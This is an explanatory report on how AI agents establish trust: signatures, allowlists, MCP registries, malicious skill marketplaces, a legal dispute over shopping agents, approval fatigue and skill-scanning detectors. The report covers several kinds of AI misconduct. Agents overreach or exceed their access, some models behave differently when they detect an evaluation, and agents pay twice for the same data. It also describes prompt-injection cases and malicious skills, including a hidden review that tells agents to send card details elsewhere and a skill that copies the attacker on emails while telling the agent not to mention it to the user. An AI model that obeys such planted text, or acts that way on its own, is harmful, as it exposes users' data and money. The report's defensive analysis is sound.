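# Trust between AI agents: allowlists, certification, attestation and delegation chains

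## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another?

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a model by the loop it runs. The agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A tool is outside software that the agent can call, such as a web search, a calendar or a payment form. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task, such as filing expenses. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

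Ordinary business software mostly exchanges data with other software that somebody picked in advance. An agent can choose what to use while it works. It may find a tool in a public catalogue, load a skill that a stranger wrote, or hand part of the job to another company's agent. Some of those tools have no human author. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In that work, signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

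One agent trusts another, in the practical sense, when it acts on what the other sends without checking all of it. The party that decides whether to accept an agent's request, claim or work is called the relying party, and it is often another agent. Its grounds for trust can include a list of approved agents kept by people, certification by a third party, signed evidence of which software a remote machine is running, authority passed down from a principal, and the agent's track record.

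The trust a job needs depends especially on how easily the delegating party can verify the result and undo it, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. A machine can check a formal proof, so it hardly matters who produced it. Open-ended research is hard to check, and nobody can take back a sent email or a completed trade. *Intelligent AI Delegation* aims for "trust calibration", meaning trust that matches what the other party can actually do. Too little trust is also a problem, since an agent that relies on nobody must do everything itself. It could instead delegate to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, an outside agent with which it has established trust, or an agent it has never worked with.

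There is an economic reason to expect more dealings with agents of that last kind. Finding a supplier, negotiating and enforcing the agreement all take time and money. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), starts from the premise that AI is reducing both, which would make it worthwhile to strike deals that were once too small to bother with. In one of its examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee for entering their street.

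### One business trip, several agents

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant to book a hotel for two nights in Lisbon, near a conference. The assistant hires a travel company's agent. That agent asks a hotel's agent for rooms and prices, chooses a room, and tells a payment service to charge the company.

The employer picked the assistant and may have a contract with the travel company. Nobody on the employee's side picked the hotel's agent or had heard of it before the confirmation came back. Almost every participant in the chain is a relying party at some point. The hotel's agent has to decide whether a paying customer stands behind the request, the payment service whether to release the money, and the assistant whether the confirmation is true. The agents also have different principals. The travel company's agent handles the employee's request but works for the travel company,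 which may earn more from some hotels than others.

### Who is it, what may it do, and will it behave well?

People use the word "trust" for three different things. Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. Authorisation is deciding what an identified party may do. Trustworthiness is how reliably an agent does what it should.

Identity itself has two parts, a name and a proof of it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists them under separate headings. Its open questions include whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. In the Lisbon trip, "the travel company's agent" could mean the company, the program, or the one copy of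 the program running this evening. A relying party that has verified one of these has not necessarily verified the others.

An agent can know who another agent is without knowing what it is authorized to do. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set parameters, according to Reid and colleagues. A supplier can be certain it is dealing with Walmart's agent but unsure whether a particular price or delivery date falls within those parameters, and therefore whether the agent has the authority to offer it.

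An agent's permissions are a poor guide to its conduct. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that hold a wallet and buy information for a client's financial decisions. The agents pay over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online resource as part of requesting it. The benchmark compares each settled charge with the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's own expense report. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. They had every permission they needed, so inspecting their credentials would not have predicted this. A client who looked only at the final answer could miss the loss, because an agent can value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing. The figure measures susceptibility to one trick in a test, so it is not a general error rate.

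A system can answer yes or no to questions of identity and permission, but trustworthiness is closer to a success rate for an agent at a given task under given conditions. Reid and colleagues describe current agents' abilities as "jagged", strong in software, where errors surface quickly, and weaker in areas such as law, where a qualified person has to check the work. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter the result. A relying party that has seen an agent write good code therefore knows little about how it would handle a hotel's cancellation terms.

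### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most technical methods for establishing trust between agents rely on a few cryptographic tools that are older than AI agents and work the same way for any software.

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or an entire language model. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. As long as the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who recorded the hash of a skill last week can therefore quickly confirm that today's copy is identical, but a match doesn't show that the skill is safe, because the original may have been malicious.

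A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed a message. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a mathematically linked public key. Signing software combines the private key with the message's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the signature matches the message, and any change to the message makes the check fail. Even with a valid signature, the message may still be false, and the key may have been stolen. To authenticate an agent live, the relying party can send it a fresh random number to sign, so that an attacker can't reuse an earlier answer.

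Many agents use something weaker, such as an API key or a bearer token. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to a service, and a bearer token is a similar string that works for whoever presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points out that neither proves identity. A service that accepts one is therefore granting permission without knowing to whom. People often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. The post recommends short-lived credentials with a narrow scope, and protocols that bind a token to a private key so that a stolen copy does not work by itself. It also warns against the common practice of giving an agent one's own password, since the service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person.

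A public key doesn't identify its owner, so a relying party needs some way to learn whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement from an issuer that a key belongs to a named party, usually with an expiry date. When a web browser opens a bank's site, it checks that an issuer on a list supplied by the browser's maker signed the bank's certificate. How far the name can be trusted depends on how carefully the issuer checked it. A valid certificate doesn't show that an agent is competent, so a hotel's agent could have one and still be bad at booking rooms. Certification, despite the similar name, is a third party's judgment that an agent met a stated standard.

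### Four ways the trip can go wrong

The hotel's agent might be an impostor that someone has set up to collect payments for rooms it does not have. Signatures and certificates protect well against this if the issuer checked identities properly and nobody has stolen a key.

An incompetent agent is harder to catch because everything about it is genuine. In an example from Reid and colleagues, set inside a single company, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that usually hold, takes the contractor for an executive from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had submitted a form with fields for airport and class, the booking agent would have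 seen that they were empty and asked.

An AI agent can be dishonest without being malicious. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which someone who does a job for another has interests of their own. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and companies, whose objectives a counterparty does not know. A travel agent that steers every customer to the hotel with the highest commission may be doing exactly what its principal wants. Tomašev and colleagues add that frontier models have behaved differently in controlled experiments when they detected an evaluation, which makes a good test result weaker evidence for a relying party.

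The remaining case is an honest agent that somebody else has taken over. An attacker can do this with a stolen key, but an agent built on a language model can also be taken over without one. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting text that the agent reads and follows as if its principal had written it. For example, a guest review on the hotel's page could contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any booking agent to send the traveller's card details to another address.

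Such attacks are already common in places where agents read one another's output. Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, in a risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues. Sixty were duplicate posts from one actor. A separate disclosure showed that anyone could edit existing posts on the platform without authenticating, so an attacker could make a post hostile after an agent had vetted it. Injected text can also instruct an agent to pass the attack on to the agents it works with.

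An agent that is following someone else's instructions still has its keys and permissions. The table shows the results the two formal checks would give in each case.

| What goes wrong | In the Lisbon trip | Identity check | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A program poses as the hotel's agent and takes the money | Fails, if keys and issuer are sound | Fails if it depends on identity; a stolen API key passes |
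| Incompetent agent | The travel company's agent books the wrong dates | Passes | Usually passes |
| Dishonest agent | The hotel's agent bills twice for one room | Passes | Passes if the payer's spending limit allows it |
| Agent taken over | A planted review redirects the traveller's data | Passes | Passes until the attacker wants something outside the agent's permissions |

Tight permissions limit the damage in the lower three rows but do not remove it. Fisher and Galluzzo caution that an agent pursuing a goal may gain more access than anyone granted it by exploiting a software flaw or finding a credential that someone left behind.

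### Who makes the rules

Whether anyone can enforce good behaviour depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation chooses every agent in the system, sets its permissions and can switch it off, so trust rests on knowing where each agent came from, or its provenance. An IT help desk whose agents route tickets to one another belongs in this tier. Knowing an agent's provenance doesn't guarantee that it is competent, however. In one empirical study that Reid and colleagues cite, roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between the agents.

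Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform, as retailers do when their pricing agents compete in Amazon's marketplace. Trust in this tier is "mediated" because a participant cannot inspect its rivals' agents but can rely on the framework to admit members, set terms and settle disputes. The participant can also no longer undo a binding commitment its agent has made to another company on its own. It needs that company's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court.

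Nobody governs open environments, and trust there exists only where it has been verified. For this tier, the report advises assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Good conduct is weak evidence because it takes many interactions to accumulate and a hostile agent can fake it. An organisation can limit what its own agent is able to do, or it can join others in voluntary standards and shared infrastructure, such as identity registries and reputation systems, which Reid and colleagues judge to be largely immature.

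The Lisbon trip involves all three tiers. The assistant and the employer's own calendar agent are under singular governance. The link between the employer and the travel company is federated because they have a contract. If the travel company's agent then finds the hotel's agent on the open web, the employer depends on an interaction that no common rules cover. A company can also end up in a higher tier by accident. If it builds a customer-service agent for human callers, that agent will be dealing with strangers' agents as soon as customers send their own.

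### How far agents deal with strangers in 2026

In mid-2026 deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in industry, even within a single organisation, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. The two dominant patterns were internal productivity agents whose output a person or a program could check, and narrow customer-facing agents under strict guardrails. Firms that did link several agents usually used a single hand-off from a router to a specialist. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents already split a job among worker agents. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms (the acknowledgements list ten people consulted on industry practice), so they cannot be used to estimate what percentage of firms follow each pattern.

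Other descriptions agree. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a research funding call, describes most current cases as teams of agents under one actor, with ecosystems of many owners beginning to emerge. According to ARIA, two people whose agents want to do business today will probably both use a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees, as in the federated tier.

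Consumers have moved faster than firms. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, quotes Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, who in October called the moment "a bit of a turning point" and credited mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. A year earlier, Lambert and others in the industry had expected growth to come from protocols that require some technical skill. Mastercard sells payment services for agents, so Lambert has an interest in the forecast. Infrastructure for agents to deal with each other is also arriving. *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service for transactions among agents in June. In November, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), from the same payments news outlet, reported that rival AI companies were working on common communication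 protocols for agents.

The largest numbers come from x402. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, cites the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that the Base blockchain had carried a total of over 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026, compared with roughly 1,500 in mid-2025. The median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. More than 87% of payments are below 10 cents. TRM Labs' *Who's Actually Paying?* reports about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents each.

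These counts are weak evidence that strangers' agents are hiring one another. Much of the spending that Chainalysis describes goes to computing power, live web data and code tools, which a program can buy from an ordinary website. TRM Labs considers it an open question how much of the traffic is real commerce and how much comes from agents rather than conventional automation. A blockchain record shows that one wallet paid another but not who controls them, so a single owner can be both buyer and seller and add to the total at almost no cost.

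## How do human-curated allowlists work, and what do they let through?

An allowlist contains approved agents, tools or publishers, and a system that uses one refuses everything else. A system that uses a blocklist refuses only what is on the list. A malicious tool published an hour ago is on neither list, so a system with a blocklist admits it, while one with an allowlist keeps it out.

In the Lisbon trip example, the employer could let its assistant connect only to booking services that the IT department has approved. The assistant would then not have to judge unfamiliar services itself, but it would depend entirely on the people who keep the list.

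### From application to removal

Services usually apply to join an allowlist. A hotel chain that wants corporate assistants to use its booking server, for example, sends the list's maintainer the server's address, a description of each tool and the name of the person responsible for the server. A reviewer compares these with the maintainer's criteria, which might require the chain to prove that it controls the domain and that its tools do only what their descriptions say. A careful reviewer also runs the tools from a test account, but a hurried one relies on the application form alone.

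If the reviewer approves, the keeper writes an entry, sometimes with conditions such as "finance department only". The entry has no effect until a program enforces it. When the assistant tries to connect, that program looks for a matching entry and blocks the connection if it finds none. If the program reads the list from a settings file that an employee can edit, an agent with access to the employee's files may be able to edit the list too. A company can avoid this by forcing all connections through a gateway, a server that only its administrators control.

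To remove a tool, the keeper deletes its entry, and the next attempt to connect fails. Deleting the entry doesn't recover any data the tool has already copied. The publisher may also come back. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security firm Snyk, describes attackers who republish the same malicious skill under new names or accounts.

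### What does an entry name?

Two lists can approve the same tool and give very different protection, because one may name its publisher and the other its exact files.

| The entry names | What the program compares | What an attacker can change without leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher | The account or signing key behind the item | Anything the publisher ships, once the attacker has the account or key |
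| A product name | A text label | Everything, if another program can carry the same label |
| A web address | The domain, which a certificate confirms | All the code running behind the address |
| A version | The label and its number | The files, if the store lets a publisher replace an existing release |
| A hash | The exact files | Nothing in the files, but anything they fetch while running |

Identifying skills by name is a weak check because skills are easy to copy. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of skill registries, reports a near-exact clone of a legitimate skill for slide presentations. The attacker had added three lines to a 484-line file, instructing the agent to run a "backup" script that silently uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. A reviewer who knew the original could easily mistake the clone for it, but the two files'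 hashes would differ completely.

A hash check does not cover instructions or code that some skills fetch from a web address each time they run. The reviewed files stay the same, so the hash still matches even if the address returns something new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such dependencies in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, and in 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious. The practice is not always hostile. Moltbook, the social platform for agents, distributes a skill that checks the site for new instructions every few hours, but whoever controls the site could redirect the agents of all 1.5 million users.

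A relying party also needs the files in order to hash them. The hotel chain's server runs on the chain's own machines, so the employer can verify the server's address but not its code, unless the machine supplies remote attestation.

People who maintain allowlists have a practical reason to prefer broad entries, such as a publisher, over hashes of individual programs. Every bug fix changes a program's hash, so a list of hashes needs a new approval for each release, and users stay on the flawed version until someone approves the new one. Approving a publisher takes one decision, but it also lets through products the reviewer has never seen.

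### Company lists and provider directories

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets a company's administrator restrict which MCP servers employees can connect it to. An allowlist entry can give a server's name, its web address or the command that starts it on the employee's machine. The name is only the label a user typed when adding the server, so a user can call any server "github". A command often downloads and runs a package without specifying a version, in which case the entry allows whatever version the package's owner published last. If the administrator sets no list, Claude Code permits every server.

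The large AI providers also keep directories of outside services for their assistants. OpenAI opened its ChatGPT app directory to outside developers in December 2025 and reviews each app before listing it. Under the rules at launch, developers had to resubmit an approved app to change its tools' names or descriptions. But they still ran the server, so they could change what a tool did without changing its description. Anthropic also reviews connectors for its Claude directory, and developers supply a test account and label tools that can alter or delete data.

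Both companies also let users connect a server by typing in its address, and neither reviews servers added this way. So for an individual, the directory is closer to a recommendation than to an allowlist. It becomes an allowlist when an employer turns off the option to add servers by address.

### A registry that lists and one that vets

The official MCP Registry, which can easily be mistaken for another reviewed directory, is a searchable catalogue of tool servers. It launched in preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol project, 2025). The registry stores no code. Each entry is a description that points to a package kept elsewhere, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. For example, "weather v1.2.0" might point to a package on npm, a public store of JavaScript code.

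The registry checks who owns a name. Under its authentication rules, a publisher who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can use only names that begin with io.github.alice. To publish under com.example, a publisher has to prove control of example.com. According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, the registry also checks that the package refers back to its registry name, which prevents a publisher from claiming somebody else's package. These checks confirm that alice published the weather server, but they don't cover what the server does with a user's location.

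The Model Context Protocol registry's documentation leaves security scanning of the servers' code to others, and the project's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, and community members can flag entries that break the rules. Servers that are low-quality or have security flaws can stay.

Vetting is meant to happen in lists built from the registry. The launch post describes private "subregistries", in which a company copies the public data and applies its own requirements. Public marketplaces can do the same. The documentation tells makers of AI applications to read from these downstream lists instead of the registry itself, since reading the registry directly would skip this vetting.

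### Websites that recognise signed agents

Many agents never use a tool server and instead open ordinary websites, whose owners have to decide whether to let them in. Browsers and bots have long identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sends a request. Any program can send any string, so an allowlist based on user-agent strings also admits any program that copies an approved one.

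Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces an agent's unverified claim of identity with a digital signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed location on its domain. The agent signs each request and states where the key is, and the website verifies the signature and checks whether the operator is on its allowlist. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so someone who intercepts it cannot use it at another site or after it expires.

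OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests in this way since 2025. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, recognises these signatures and lets site owners admit known signers. Each allowlist entry identifies a publisher, so the site learns that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer sent it, whether that customer approved the purchase, or whether the agent is acting on a planted instruction.

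Under this scheme, a shop also can't refuse every visitor absent from the allowlist, because human visitors don't sign their requests and the shop can't turn them away. An agent that omits the signature and behaves like an ordinary browser will therefore look like a human visitor, and the shop must detect it by other means.

### What got through in the skill marketplaces

Open skill marketplaces list entries without reviewing them first. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the open-source personal agent OpenClaw.

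At the start of February, the firm Koi Security reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, and their instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and wallets. The attack didn't require a flaw in OpenClaw, because the user or the agent installed the malware by following the documentation.

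Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined 3,984 skills that ClawHub was hosting or had once hosted, and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Their figure is lower than Koi's partly because they counted only manually confirmed cases and had no time to review everything their scanner flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published on 5 February, including some that other researchers had already reported. Download counts were not a reliable sign of safety, because several malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed, and publishers can inflate the counts. Some attackers put their malware in password-protected archives, which a scanner cannot open, and gave the password in the instructions.

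The study by Liu and colleagues covers far more skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which find skills by crawling public GitHub repositories. Neither registry vets what it indexes. The researchers narrowed the collection down in stages:

1. They searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored passwords or hiding code, and had a language model read the prose. This flagged 4,287 skills.
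2. They ran each flagged skill for up to 60 seconds at a time in an isolated environment stocked with decoy passwords and keys. In 762 cases they recorded something suspicious, such as a connection to a server that the documentation did not mention.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

Most of the 605 that they cleared at the last stage were legitimate tools whose behaviour looked suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. A list keeper who rejected everything suspicious would have excluded them too.

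Of the 632 harmful elements in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in the plain-language instruction file and 8.5% in executable code. One email skill told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message sent to several people, and not to mention it to the user. A reviewer who checks only the code will miss this instruction because it is written in plain English.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and together they covered 15 industries. They all contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials, and they all installed software from the attacker's server. Requiring publishers to prove control of a brand's domain before using its name would have obstructed this operation but done little against the other 72 confirmed cases. The 0.16% also depends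 heavily on this one actor, so it is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

The true number of malicious skills is almost certainly higher than 157. The researchers examined 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks their tests had missed. At that rate, the whole unconfirmed group would contain about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that had not fired during the test period, and the study does not establish how many of those were hostile. The researchers also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

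After the researchers reported their findings, the registries' maintainers removed or de-indexed all 157 skills. They handled removal well but admission poorly, since some of the skills had been public for up to three months. De-indexing also removes only the pointer to a skill and leaves copies on users' machines. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found more than 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as before, and it is unclear who could review them all.

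There is some evidence that curation helps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also scanned the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, and found no critical problems, whereas 13.4% of skills on ClawHub had them. But they compared only the most popular skills on skills.sh with every skill ClawHub had ever hosted, so the difference can't be attributed to curation alone.

### The power to refuse

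An allowlist is appealing after ClawHavoc because any program can enforce it and it can stop an attack that no scanner has seen before. Users also know whom to ask when something harmful gets in, which they don't when an automatic index lists a stranger's skill.

An allowlist excludes honest newcomers along with thieves. A two-person firm with an excellent booking agent starts without an entry, and without one it cannot build the track record that might persuade a reviewer to add it. A list keeper with few reviewers has good reason to start with companies it has heard of. It may also have reasons unrelated to safety for leaving an applicant out, particularly when the applicant is a competitor.

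These motives are central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon requires agents in its store to identify themselves, but Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string announcing the assistant. SCC Online (2026) reports that the string would have enabled Amazon to block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to its complaint, quoted by PPC Land, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded the barrier.

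Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Comet's agent from the site. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. It threw the order out on 4 August.

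The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when an agent shops there. The judges held that the customer does, because the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken the hacking laws. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

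Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to set the terms on which agents enter and are best placed to guard against "rogue actions", according to MLex's summary (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The decision concerns only preliminary relief under two statutes, and the judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court did not order Amazon to admit anyone, so a site can still keep a list and enforce it by technical means. But Amazon has lost, for now, the use of hacking law against the maker of an agent that gets around the list. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account, points out that the reasoning could shift legal exposure to the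 customers, who are the ones bound by the terms.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Constantin notes that both the block and the complaint rest on contract law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

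Some of Amazon's objections to Muse are ones that any careful reviewer would raise. Amazon says that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta disputes the second point and says that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. An outside examiner could settle both questions. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages. This complaint is much closer to Perplexity's account of Amazon's motives, because Amazon recommends products on those pages.

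Amazon also has its own shopping tools. Rufus recommends products and manages carts, and Buy For Me lets customers buy from other brands within Amazon's app (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that agents that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. That principle is reasonable, and it would also apply to Buy For Me. If Meta, Google and OpenAI identified their agents and passed an independent check of their password handling, Amazon would have to admit them or explain what else it objects to.

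## How many agents can people evaluate, and can automated vetting take over?

A careful allowlist requires someone to check each entry. SkillsMP, one of the registries that index skills without vetting them, covers more than four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026). If a reviewer took 30 minutes to read a skill's instructions and scripts and try it from a test account, reviewing the whole registry once would take two million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 1,000 people.

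The 30 minutes per skill is an assumption, but even at three minutes the pass would take 100 person-years. Skipping exact copies would save a little time. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) downloaded about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. Removing duplicates cut the total by about a fifth, to 238,180.

Reviewers would also have to keep up with changes. If a tenth of the four million skills changed each month and each change took ten minutes to check, updates alone would occupy 400 people full time. The real rate of change is unclear. Holzbauer and colleagues examined code repositories containing skills that scanners had flagged and found that 47.4% had changed within the past week, though not necessarily in the skill itself.

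Some problems arise only when skills or agents are combined. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that a harmless-looking skill can tell an agent to install a second, malicious one. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. At half an hour per review, checking 1,000 agents individually takes 500 hours, while checking every pair takes about 250,000 hours, or 125 person-years. Most pairs will never interact and need no review, but a company whose agents look for partners on the open web can't tell in advance which pairs will.

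### Span of control and approval fatigue

A company could skip the advance review and have an employee approve each step as an agent reaches it. For the Lisbon trip, the employee would get a separate request before her assistant contacted the travel company's agent, before it shared her dates and before it paid.

In management research, "span of control" is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to AI and ask how many agents an expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. They give no number, because the answer depends on the task, and critical work may justify closer and more expensive supervision. The time needed to answer agents' requests also limits the number. If each agent asks for permission every two minutes and a careful answer takes 20 seconds, one person can serve at most six agents, with no time left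 for anything else.

However, people tend to stop examining requests after seeing many of them, which is called approval fatigue. The best data come from coding agents, which often ask before they run a command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

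Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which it replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

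Independent researchers have found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Participants explicitly approved most of this overreach, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Participants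 set most of these rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent made a request.

Part of the problem is that approval requests contain little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A request to hire an unfamiliar booking agent would be just as hard to judge from the agent's name.

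People can also miss faults when they check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent whose work was sometimes faulty. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks and remained confident in the result.

### Six detectors on trial

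Software can read skills far more cheaply than people can. One detector that Yang and colleagues tested costs about a tenth of a cent and takes 78 seconds per skill when it runs on Qwen3.6, an open-weight model. Scanning four million skills would cost under $5,000 and take one machine about ten years, or 100 machines about five weeks.

Marketplaces already use such detectors, but the results are hard to believe. NVIDIA's skillspector, for example, recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Yang and colleagues tested how reliable six detectors are on seven datasets. The paper's tables add up to 1,477 skills (886 malicious and 591 benign), although its abstract gives the total as 1,147. Two of the datasets come from real marketplaces, and researchers built the other five to contain known attacks.

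Before the test, the team rechecked the labels on the marketplace skills and counted a skill as malicious only if it showed intent to compromise the user. Liu and colleagues had confirmed 157 skills as malicious in their survey of 98,380, but only 95 of them met this definition. Of the rest, 34 were benign and 28 were either risky without being hostile or too ambiguous to classify. In the other marketplace dataset, 148 of 193 met the definition. Even specialists with plenty of time can therefore disagree about what counts as an attack.

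The table gives each detector's errors. The four that use a language model ran on Qwen3.6.

| Detector | Used by a marketplace | Method | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Yes | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Yes | Rules and a language model | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Yes | Language-model agent | 12.5% | 13.6% |
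| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Yes | Rules and a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | No | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | No | Checklist that a coding agent follows | 7.0% | 6.3% |

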